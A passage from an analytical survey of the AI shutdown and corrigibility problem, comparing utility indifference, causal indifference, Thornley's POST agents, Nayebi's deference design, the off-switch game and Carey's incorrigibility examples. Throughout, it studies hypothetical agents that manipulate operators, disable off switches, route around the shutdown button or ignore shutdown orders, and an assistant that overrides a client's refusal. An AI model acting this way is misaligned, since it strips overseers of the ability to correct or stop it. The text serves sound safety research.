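Even under the four conditions discussed earlier, utility indifference guarantees obedience only to requests that arrive, which falls short of this definition. Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, a variant they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent supposes that someone set the instruction to "continue" and scores the result under N, then supposes that someone set it to "shut down" and scores the result under S. It adds the two scores, ignoring its own influence on which instruction arrives. In the construction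 example, stoppable machinery now scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and unstoppable machinery scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent builds the stoppable kind. Holtman has come to a similar view of what went wrong in 2015, and now attributes it to the use of a conditional probability where the design needed a causal counterfactual.

The theorem for causal indifference assumes that the agent's best policies already ensure vigilance and caution, and proves only that a large enough penalty for ignoring requests ensures obedience. The assumption can fail. In the earlier example of an operator who might want the AI shut down, a causally indifferent AI manipulates the operator just as a utility-indifferent one does.

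Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any chosen reward subject to the constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. It is sound by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the human. They concede that applying the algorithm directly would require the human's true utility function, and that anyone who had that could build an agent to maximise it instead.

### No preference about length

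Thornley's theorems left open whether an agent could give up Completeness and remain useful, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) argues that it could. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers an option if it always picks it over the alternative, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

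Thornley argues that this does not imply the agent will resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, every trajectory length has some chance of occurring, so the agent is choosing between lotteries that cover the same lengths.

The argument then needs an assumption about competence. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop that picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. If the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between outcomes it doesn't rank, it compares its options one length at a time. It chooses an option that is better for some length and no worse for any, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. Thornley calls this Neutrality.

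Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, whereas a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip in each row. The main attraction of the design is that the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is still bad. Thornley presents it as a third line of defence, in case attempts to give agents good goals and attempts to make them averse to resisting shutdown both fail.

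Neutrality often doesn't determine which option an agent should choose. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown is early, and the second is better if it is late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. If a dollar counts equally in both cases, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

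It would also invest if early shutdown were 99% likely, even though the first option would then be worth $1 on average and the second only $0.03. Designers can choose how heavily each length counts, but the weights don't change when the agent learns that shutdown is near. Like Holtman's factory manager, the agent has no stake in the button because it doesn't plan for the button being pressed.

#### Exploitation

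Decision theorists commonly worry that a series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences worse off. Suppose the agent expects to discover 3 facts in a long trajectory. It swaps this for a short trajectory with 5 facts, and then swaps that for a long one with 2. It has no preference between the options in either swap, but it ends up with one fact fewer than it started with. An agent that foresaw this might protect itself by completing its preferences, which would give it preferences about shutdown again.

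Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, by refusing any trade that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choices then depend on its past. Thornley's argument requires only that an agent can behave this way. The agent can therefore avoid exploitation without completing its preferences, but whether it will do so by this method depends on its training.

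#### When resisting costs nothing

The theorem against resisting shutdown applies when, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better for some trajectory length and no worse for any. Thornley thinks this is true in almost all situations, because resisting uses resources that the agent could use for its goals.

One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

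In another exception, surviving a shutdown attempt is evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose it therefore expects 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resists and shutdown is late. Resisting is now better if shutdown is late and worse if it is early, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, because surviving with little effort is stronger evidence of power, so the agent will resist only feebly. In his example, feeble resistance raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%.

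That reply doesn't help with Soares and colleagues' coin example. Suppose the agent's next step is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Without losing any utility, the agent can build an arm that shuts it down before that step if the coin lands tails. Humans may also shut it down early, so early and late shutdown are both possible whether or not it builds the arm. Early shutdown is worth 0 in either case. Late shutdown is worth 5 on average without the arm and 10 with it, because the arm allows late shutdown only after heads. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the arm.

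### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025) rewards deference directly. In Nayebi's version of the off-switch game, the assistant has the usual three moves and can also send messages to the human. Its score is a weighted sum of five components, with the heaviest first:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
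3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a set of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task itself, whose value has a fixed upper and lower limit.

Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 1. On the first component, waiting scores 20 more than acting, while the other four together can change the score by at most 6 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 19. The assistant therefore always waits, whatever it believes about the human. A car built to this design would ask for the toddler's approval, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' car ignores the toddler. Once the assistant waits, the rules of the game put the human's decision into effect, so it needs no further incentive to obey.

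The drawback is that the assistant does nothing without permission. The truthfulness component also gives silence the maximum score, so it doesn't ensure that the human learns what she needs to know to decide well. Nayebi assumes that she is vigilant when proving that the design benefits her, whereas Carey and Everitt required the agent to ensure her vigilance.

Nayebi also allows for errors in the learned components and in planning, and proves that the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the size of these errors. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error across all possible histories. The paper's abstract instead describes the error as a mean square, which can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large.

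The 2025 version of the theorem for many rounds limits the chance that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but it applies only if the assistant gives very little weight to anything beyond the current round. One of the safety margins must exceed a quantity that depends on γ, the weight of each round relative to the one before. That margin is always less than the fourth component's weight, and the quantity is always more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, however far apart the weights are spread.

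The same theorem's guarantee that the human benefits is even narrower, applying only if there are no errors and the task has the highest possible value in every round.

Nayebi defines the action that creates subagents so that they inherit the same five components. An attacker could still overwrite those components, so someone might need to check an assistant afterwards. But Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program halts. A universal safety checker could therefore determine which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

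Checking a limited number of steps is more promising. Nayebi presents an efficient randomised method of doing this that needn't reveal a company's model or its users' data. But the definition of safety requires the probability of misbehaviour to be exactly zero, and a manageable number of random tests can't distinguish zero from one in a trillion.

A revised version, Nayebi (2026), claims the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The revised design measures the assistant's impact against what would have happened if it had done nothing for one step, instead of against a frozen world. It also adds penalties for changing the probability that the off switch is pressed and for altering the assistant's own values.

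Benavoli and colleagues also rank compliance above the task, and they combine the two traditions in one formalism. In their assistance game, the machine serves preferences it has to learn, as in the off-switch game, and an instruction works as a command, as in Soares and colleagues' model.

The traditions still disagree about what a machine should do when it has good reason to think an instruction is mistaken. Suppose the machine knows that its action is worth 10, and that the human wrongly says "shut down" 10% of the time. The robot in the off-switch game ignores the human and gets 10, while a machine that ranks compliance first obeys and gets 9 on average. Designers can easily calculate this loss using the shared formalism, but they still have to decide whether to accept it.

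### The old counterexamples

A design can satisfy its own requirements and still leave the original problem unsolved. One test is to apply each design to the cases where utility indifference failed: machinery that takes slightly fewer resources to build if it ignores the button, an arm that presses the button if a coin lands tails, and an operator whom the agent can benefit from manipulating.

| Design | Cheaper unstoppable machinery | Arm that presses on tails | Profitable manipulation |
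|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Avoids it, if S counts the machinery's effects | Gains nothing from it | Manipulates |
| Carey and Everitt's algorithm | Rules it out | Gains nothing from it | Rules it out |
| Thornley | Builds it, unless its other preferences count against it | Builds it | Manipulates |
| Nayebi | Rules it out by definition | Penalises it in the 2026 version | Penalises lies but not silence |

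Benavoli and colleagues' requirements don't cover these cases, because their machine chooses after the instruction has arrived.

Holtman's design comes closest to solving the problem as Soares and colleagues posed it. It keeps their two utility functions and fixes two of the faults they found. The agent still manipulates when manipulation in itself increases N, because until the button is pressed it does whatever a maximiser of N would do, as the fifth desideratum requires. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all six desiderata and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

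Carey and Everitt's algorithm does best in the table, but only because its constraints already contain the answer to the harder problem of what is good for the human. Nayebi's design turns the requirements into the objective, so the problem becomes how to define and measure deference, truth and impact in a real system, which may well be easier. Thornley's proposal is a real alternative to a utility function that covers every outcome, and it works in the case it was built for, where resisting shutdown uses up resources and gains the agent nothing. The table puts it at a disadvantage because interfering benefits the agent in all three cases.

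Holtman's claim that researchers had mostly solved the technical problem met similar objections. One reader thought the 2019 design would be a big deal if it solved the mathematical problem that had defeated Soares and colleagues. But the reader thought it was misleading to call the technical problem mostly solved, because people can write down a good utility function without knowing how to train a system to have it. Another suspected that agents built this way could not do anything new and impressive. Holtman told an earlier critic that people were expecting proofs of perfect safety, which nobody can provide, and that his methods were meant to reduce risk.

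That critic had also asked how an agent would distinguish a human pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent doesn't need to, because any press stops it. Holtman preferred an occasional accidental shutdown to relying on a system that had to recognise humans correctly in every emergency.

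## What each kind of proof entitles one to conclude

At first sight, the negative and positive results disagree. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proves that agents meeting six conditions will interfere with their shutdown button if they have a preference about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot will leave its off switch to a rational human. Whether these results conflict depends on what "every" and "some" refer to in each of them:

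- Failure proof: for this design, there is some situation in which the agent violates a desideratum.
- Class theorem: every agent that meets these conditions interferes with the button, in every state of a defined kind where it prefers one outcome to the other.
- Deference theorem: in this game, with this kind of human, waiting is best for a robot with any belief of a certain kind.
- What an engineer needs: there is some design that people can build and that meets the desiderata in every situation it will encounter.

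Refuting the engineer's sentence requires showing that every design people can build goes wrong in some situation it will encounter. A failure proof shows this for one design, if the situation will arise. A class theorem shows it for many designs at once, but not for any design that violates one of its conditions. Establishing the engineer's sentence requires showing that one design works everywhere, but a deference theorem covers only a single game.

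A proof that every situation has some safe payoff for shutting down also doesn't show that some payoff is safe in every situation. In the earlier example of a fixed payoff for shutting down, any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe when carrying on is worth 10. If carrying on becomes worth 20 and manipulation still lowers the robot's total payoff by 1, the safe range moves to between 17.75 and 20.25, so no single payoff is safe in both situations. Similarly, a series of deference theorems, each with a robot made for its own game, could leave engineers without one robot that defers in all the games.

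### The off-switch robot and the First Theorem

Thornley's First Theorem appears to conflict most sharply with the off-switch game. Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot would rather run than shut down. It waits for the human to decide, because waiting is worth 6, whereas the First Theorem seems to imply that it will disable the switch.

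The robot's moves match the actions in the First Theorem well enough. Waiting leaves a 40% chance of a press, disabling the switch reduces it to zero, and switching itself off has the same effect as a guaranteed press. But the theorem also requires that the actions change nothing except the chance of a press.

The off-switch game does not meet this requirement. If the robot waits and the human lets it proceed, the action must be good, so running is worth 10. If the robot disables the switch, it also runs when the human would have stopped it, so running is worth only 2. By making sure it stays on, the robot loses more than it gains.

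Now suppose that the switch operates at random, still with a 40% chance of a press.

| | Rational human | Random switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press if the robot waits | 40% | 40% |
| Value of running after waiting | 10 | 2 |
| Value of running after disabling the switch | 2 | 2 |
| Expected value of waiting | 6 | 1.2 |
| Expected value of disabling the switch | 2 | 2 |
| What the robot does | Waits | Disables the switch |

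With the random switch, the robot's prospects if it keeps running are the same whether or not the switch is pressed, so the First Theorem applies. It correctly predicts that the robot will disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model when they replace the human with chance. The two theorems give the same result where their settings overlap.

A deference theorem and a failure proof can both be true of the same robot because they cover different situations. The robot defers to a rational human, but it violates the second desideratum when the switch is random.

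#### What counts as the same trajectory

The argument so far assumes that a trajectory includes what the action does to the human, but Thornley's definition doesn't specify how much detail a state contains. If states describe only the robot's own movements, a robot that gets permission and a robot that disables the switch do exactly the same thing afterwards, so their trajectories differ only in how they treated the switch.

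Under this sparser description, the game fits the setting of the First Theorem, so the robot must violate one of the six conditions. It violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because it values the trajectory with permission at 10 and the one without at 2.

The fuller description is better because whether an action helps or harms somebody is a fact about the world, and a description of the world should normally include it. The sparser description also mixes the robot's preferences with its beliefs. If the human started pressing at random, the trajectory with permission would fall in value from 10 to 2, although the robot would still care about the same thing.

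Neither description produces a contradiction, but they suggest different lessons for a designer. Under the sparser description, the robot looks like an agent with an aversion to manipulating its button, which Thornley doubted that anyone could train reliably. The off-switch robot's reluctance applies to every method of interference, because the robot would lose the same information by building a decoy button as by cutting a wire. But the size of that reluctance is only 4 in this example, and a larger gain from disabling the switch would outweigh it.

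On the fuller description, the robot meets all six conditions and still leaves the switch alone. It also has many preferences about shutting down, as the Second Theorem implies for an agent without preferential gaps. This qualifies Thornley's advice that to be sure an agent won't manipulate its button, we must be sure it violates at least one condition. We could instead be sure that the agent will never be in a state where a press is uninformative, but that would be difficult to guarantee, since accidents and intruders can press buttons too.

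The off-switch theorem is less in tension with the work of Soares and colleagues, whose theorems are about other utility functions. But they also argued informally that uncertainty about its utility function would not make an agent corrigible, because it would still resist correction of mistakes in how it works out what is right. The off-switch theorem doesn't contradict this, because the game gives the robot a correct account of how the human's choices relate to her interests, so there is no such mistake to correct.

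### What a negative theorem rules out

Physicists have a longer history with negative results, which they call no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so at least one assumption must be dropped. Dardashti (2021) points out in *No-Go Theorems* that the proof alone doesn't show which assumption to drop. Dardashti divides each result into a goal, some physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework of the proof, and sometimes background beliefs. Someone who accepts the proof can respond by changing any of these.

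Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. Physicists had hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle. Between 1964 and 1967 they proved a series of theorems against this, ending with one by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula, and most work on the idea stopped. Over the next few years, three groups with other aims managed to combine the symmetries, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the groups mentioned the Coleman–Mandula theorem in their first papers. They had used a more general kind of algebra than the one assumed in the theorem.

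Dardashti concludes from cases like this that no-go theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems". Researchers can use them to identify changes that might make the goal achievable, but the theorems are unreliable grounds for abandoning it.

Thornley's First Theorem fits this scheme well. The goal is a useful agent that leaves its button alone, the assumptions are the six conditions, and the framework is a state with three actions that change only the chance of a press. Thornley uses the theorem much as Dardashti recommends, by asking whether a useful agent could violate each condition in turn. But the off-switch robot avoids the theorem's conclusion by falling outside the framework, which checking the conditions would miss. Thornley states that the actions may change only the chance of a press, and later relaxes this restriction to allow for the cost of interfering with the button,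 but not for what a press might reveal.

A class theorem entitles a reader to conclude that either the goal of a shutdownable and useful agent or at least one of the theorem's assumptions has to change. Choosing to drop Completeness, as Thornley does in later work, requires further argument about what engineers can train and what would make an agent safer. When Benavoli and colleagues summarise Thornley's result as showing that shutdownable and useful agents are impossible, they treat the goal as the only thing that could change.

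A proof's conditions also need checking. In 1932, John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no hidden-variable theory could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of the proof's assumptions was equivalent to its conclusion, but according to Dardashti, two physicists still described the result as "rather decisive" in 1963. Nayebi's no-go proposition is open to a similar objection, because its definition of the environments already makes tampering advantageous.

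#### Ambitious and modest goals

A theorem against an ambitious goal may not apply to a more modest one. Cuffaro (2015) makes this point about quantum physics in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*. Some theorems limit what kind of theory could describe the world, but do not limit which classical systems people could build to reproduce quantum statistics.

Soares and colleagues want an agent with no incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. An engineer might settle for the weaker goal of an agent that doesn't prevent a press in any situation it will actually meet. A proof that an agent fails counts against this weaker goal only if the situation it describes could arise in practice.

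The construction machinery easily passes this test because a capable agent will often write software for other machines. The coin and the mechanical arm are more contrived, but Soares and colleagues argue that the same incentive could be disastrous in a more complex setting.

A proof that a design fails in some situation justifies discarding that design for any job in which the situation could occur, but not for every job. Carey and Everitt's four conditions, for example, describe where utility indifference would still work. Such a proof gives even less reason to reject designs that nobody has tried, though Holtman complained that readers of the 2015 paper rejected them anyway.

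### What a model can refute

People can learn from a model even if it doesn't resemble any real system. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, holds that they learn from it when it justifies a change in their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. An imaginary case can be enough to justify that change if the hypothesis is that something is impossible or has only one possible cause.

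Grüne-Yanoff's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of token at random on a checkerboard and moved any token if more than half of its neighbours were of the other kind. The tokens ended up sharply segregated. No real city works like this, but many people had believed that segregation required racist preferences. The model gave them a reason to doubt this, because a preference for not being in the minority could produce the same pattern.

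The off-switch game likewise refutes the claim that every rational agent with a goal will resist being switched off. Its robot has a goal and maximises expected utility, yet it waits for the human to decide whether to switch it off. Since the claim is about what rationality requires, a consistent model is enough to refute it, without anyone building the robot. The earlier cases of human error showed that the game also refutes the opposite claim, that a machine would resist only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

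How much anyone learns from the off-switch theorem depends on what they believed beforehand. Soares and colleagues wrote that an agent has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown for "almost any" utility function. The theorem's exception is consistent with that claim, though it would refute a claim about every utility function. The theorem doesn't establish how common such exceptions are.

*No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) objects to this general approach, arguing that highly simplified models cannot teach us about real systems unless we add information about those systems. The objection applies to anyone who infers from the game that people could build a machine like the robot. They would also need evidence that some training method produces a machine that serves a person's interests and is suitably unsure what those interests are. The game still counts against the claim about rationality,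 because that claim isn't about any particular real system.

### From the game to real machines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for more than a counterexample. They compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model that stands in for many complicated cases. The theorem doesn't show that their game's core insight, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, carries over to settings with many humans and machines, deception and even physical coercion, though they believe it will and may be right.

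*Credible Worlds*, by the economist Robert Sugden (2000), considers how one might justify an inference from a model to the real world. It treats the model as an imaginary world and the inference as inductive, like expecting one city to resemble others. The inference is stronger if the result is robust, meaning that it still holds when details of the model change. But robustness only shows that the result also holds in other models. The model must also be credible, meaning that its world could be real given what we know about how things work. Sugden compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as people might.

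The off-switch result is fairly robust. Deference persists under changes to the payoffs, other kinds of uncertainty and a moderate amount of human error. But some changes eliminate it, and Sugden recommends finding out which assumptions are "doing the work".

Suppose the robot no longer shares the human's payoff. It is still unsure whether the action is worth +10 or −10, with the same probabilities, but now to itself. The human's interests are unrelated to the robot's, and she still presses the switch 40% of the time. Her decision gives the robot no information about its payoff, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and disabling the switch is worth 2. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though it is as uncertain as before. Uncertainty makes the original robot defer only because the human's choice gives it information about what it is trying to achieve.

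The shared payoff is also the hardest assumption to believe. The single action and round numbers are harmless simplifications, but the game also assumes a machine whose payoff is, by definition, whatever a person wants. Thornley notes that creating agents that always do what people want has so far proved difficult. The game is least informative about machines with the wrong goal, which are the ones people most need to be able to switch off.

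Philosophers also disagree about what a toy model's credibility is evidence for. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges the idea that a credible toy model is evidence that its result is even possible. A cautious reader can treat the off-switch theorem as a refutation of the claim about every rational agent, and as a source of hypotheses to test on real systems.

### How results can accumulate without a solution

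Researchers could keep proving theorems of all these kinds without getting closer to the design an engineer needs. Federico Laudisa, in *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), complains of a "no-go industry" in physics that keeps looking for stricter negative results, even though the conditions of the existing ones are hard to justify. Positive results carry a similar risk. Sugden warns that theory becomes just a game when theorists work entirely in the world of models, citing chess, which began as a model of warfare.

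There is no end of designs to refute, so a failure proof helps most when it identifies a fault that the next design can avoid. Somebody could prove that a fixed payoff of 12 fails in the earlier example, then prove the same for 13 and 14. Soares and colleagues' first two theorems are more useful than any number of such proofs because they explain why payoffs fail when they are too low or too high. That explanation led to the correction term, and the correction term's failure led to causal indifference, which does build the stoppable machinery.

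Deference theorems are also easy to produce, because a theorist who is free to choose both the robot and the game can usually find a pair that works. A new theorem brings engineers closer to a solution if it covers the same robot in a situation where that robot might fail. Applying new designs to the old counterexamples tests them in this way.

Class theorems improve when someone proves the same conclusion from weaker conditions, but those conditions can still include the assumption that matters most. Dardashti describes how physicists working on symmetries in the 1960s relaxed one restriction after another. McGlinn's 1964 theorem assumed a particular way of building the combined symmetry, O'Raifeartaigh's 1965 theorem dropped that assumption, and Coleman and Mandula's 1967 theorem removed a further limit on the size of the symmetry group. All three assumed the same kind of algebra, and physicists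 had to drop that assumption to avoid the theorems' conclusion.

In work on shutdown, the corresponding assumption might be that one stable set of preferences governs everything an agent does. Agents with utility indifference, the agents in Thornley's theorems and the off-switch robot all have preferences of this kind, so more theorems about such agents would not test that assumption.

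## Does deference survive errors in the agent's own beliefs?

People need a shutdown button most when something else has already gone wrong, which may include the agent's understanding of what they want. The off-switch theorem leaves this case out. It assumes that the robot, though it may be unsure what its action is worth to the human, is right about how her decisions relate to that worth. The robot's model is misspecified if it is wrong about this relationship, or about which things she might want, and the robot's own learning can't correct the error.

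Soares and colleagues warned, before the off-switch game existed, that uncertainty about its utility function would not make an agent accept correction of how it learns. In their deliberately crude example, designers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and plan to express dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The agent sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. A complaint can change its view of which drug to use but not its goal of maximising satisfaction, so the agent resists anyone who tries to switch it off and end the drugging.

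### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, is associated with a more general version of this warning, the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response from Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

Suppose an AI thinks that people have one of three utility functions, all equally likely. It is more capable than they are, and it has three options:

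- Act now on a guess, which is worth 10 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, or 3.3 on average.
- Shut down and leave the job to people, who know what they want but are less capable. This is worth 6.
- Stay on, watch people until it knows which function is theirs, and then act. This is worth 10.

If the AI had only the first two options, it would shut down. The third lets it keep learning, which its uncertainty gives it a reason to do, and shutting down would interrupt that learning. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it has no more reason to defer to them than an agent with a fixed goal has. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown from the start.

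If one of the three functions is correct, people may have no reason to object, since they get 10 instead of 6. This is the case in which Hadfield-Menell argued that a robot would not need an off switch. But suppose none of the three is correct and the outcome the AI scores as 10 is a disaster. An attempt to switch it off can't reveal this to the AI, because staying on looks better under every possibility it considers. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is unsure which colour humans like best but certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

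The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about misspecification. The agent's uncertainty can give people time to find the mistake, but designers still need a learning method that converges on correct beliefs.

### Carey's counterexamples

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* illustrates the worry with a numerical example. An agent can choose a safe option, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's value and can give the agent orders. The engineers have programmed the agent correctly in 90% of cases, but in the rest a sign error makes it score the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The agent doesn't know that such an error is possible.

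A faulty agent takes the risky option whatever she orders, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, she loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game is worth

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

so no strategy gives her a positive expected payoff.

Now suppose she can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent starts the risky option but before any harm occurs. The faulty agent ignores the order because it still expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so the game's value remains negative.

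A hard-coded override solves this unless the agent can avoid the shutdown button. If the agent must shut down when told to, the human can order the safe option and then order a shutdown if the agent heads for the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. (She could get 1.45 by also letting the agent take the risky option when it is good.) But if the agent can reach the risky option by a route that avoids the button, the faulty agent takes that route because the human might press the button by mistake, and the loss of 50 returns.

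Carey then tries two repairs. The first gives the agent a reward of 100 for shutting down, but then both sound and faulty agents shut down, and the human gets nothing. The second is the crude form of utility indifference described earlier, which compensates the agent only once it has reached the button. This repair works if the detour lowers the agent's reward by 0.01, but fails if the detour raises it by 0.01, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts.

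| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | Value to the human | Desiderata violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may ignore the shutdown order | Ignores it | Negative | First |
| Hard-coded override | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple strategy | None |
| Override, with a way round the button | Avoids the button | Negative | Second and fourth |
| The same, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound agent also does | 0 | Third |
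| Crude indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple strategy | None |
| Crude indifference, detour gains 0.01 | Avoids the button | Negative | Second and fourth |

The last column applies the 2015 requirements to an assistance game. Carey treats the detour as a violation of the fourth requirement, on subagents, because it could also represent an agent removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. The fifth, on pursuing the normal goal, is missing from the list. The violations of the other four come from different attempts to patch the same system, so no single agent violates them all.

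The third column uses the standard that matters in the off-switch game, the human's own payoff. The two standards gave different answers about the toddler in the self-driving car, but here the faulty agent should have obeyed by both standards. Someone who cares only about good outcomes, not obedience for its own sake, therefore has as much reason to worry about these games as Soares and colleagues would.

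The negative values depend on the numbers chosen. If the possible loss were 20 instead of 50, the first game would be worth 0.45 to the human, but the faulty agent would still ignore the same orders, so its disobedience is the more general result. The disobedience doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, because the theorem measures payoffs by the robot's beliefs, and the faulty agent believes it is doing well. Carey expects real systems to contain some errors because they will rely on approximations and rules of thumb, and thinks a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar trouble.

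### Features that the robot doesn't know about

Carey's agent has one bug. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied more generally which errors make a robot too obedient or not obedient enough. In their game, the human gives an order in every round, and the robot follows it or does something else. The robot uses her orders to estimate how much she cares about various features of an action, such as its cost.

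If the robot's model of the human is right, some disobedience is useful. A robot that acts on its best estimate of the human's preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. As the robot learns those preferences, it comes to follow only correct orders.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots whose list included irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct list, and they eventually did just as well. Robots whose list was missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

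Suppose a robot is booking one of three flights, and the only feature it knows about is price. The flights cost £100, £200 and £300. The human orders the £200 flight because it is the only one with a step-free transfer. The robot can't explain this order, since someone who prefers low prices would choose the £100 flight and someone who prefers high prices would choose the £300 one. It therefore concludes that she has made a mistake and books a different flight. If its model had included step-free transfers, it could have explained the order and followed it.

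A robot's error about how often the human makes mistakes may do less damage. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot is immune to this error if it uses the preferences that make her past orders most probable. Misjudging her reliability multiplies all of its estimated preference weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot, which also takes its prior beliefs into account, isn't immune. The cruder method is therefore more robust to this error, at least if humans are noisily rational, as the proof assumes, though Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not.

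The cruder robot also provides a way to detect missing features. If its list of features is complete, it should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order on its own. Milli and colleagues made the robot obey its first ten orders while checking how often it would have agreed. If it disagreed too often, it kept obeying permanently. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

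Carey found an error that this test misses. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. The human keeps ordering the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then chooses the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders permanently.

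### Agents that may not learn what people want

The off-switch theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 result on the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's result assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means replacing each probability with the probability given the new evidence. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so real machines can only approximate it. An agent that thinks it might update incorrectly can sometimes do better by refusing free information. So can an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, because evidence may mislead it.

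This objection has little force against the original off-switch game. If the human is rational, waiting for her decision does as well as the better of acting and switching off, whether the action is good or bad, so even a very cautious robot has no reason not to wait. Her decision also takes effect automatically, so the robot can't spoil it by updating its beliefs badly. The objection matters once she can make mistakes, or once the robot has to interpret her answer and act on it. For example, a robot that considers only worst cases would switch itself off instead of waiting for a human who might wrongly approve a harmful action.

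Neth's other, more serious objection adapts Russell's example of an AI assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for its client. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average.

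Now suppose that there is a probability e that the answer the assistant receives is the opposite of what she wants. It may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking and then doing as she says is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

If e is above about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking.

The assistant would still be happy to hear her answer if it could make the final decision itself. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book even after hearing "no", because it would expect the booking to be worth about 2.8. An agent can therefore value information about people's preferences without being willing to defer to them, which weakens the analogy with Good's theorem.

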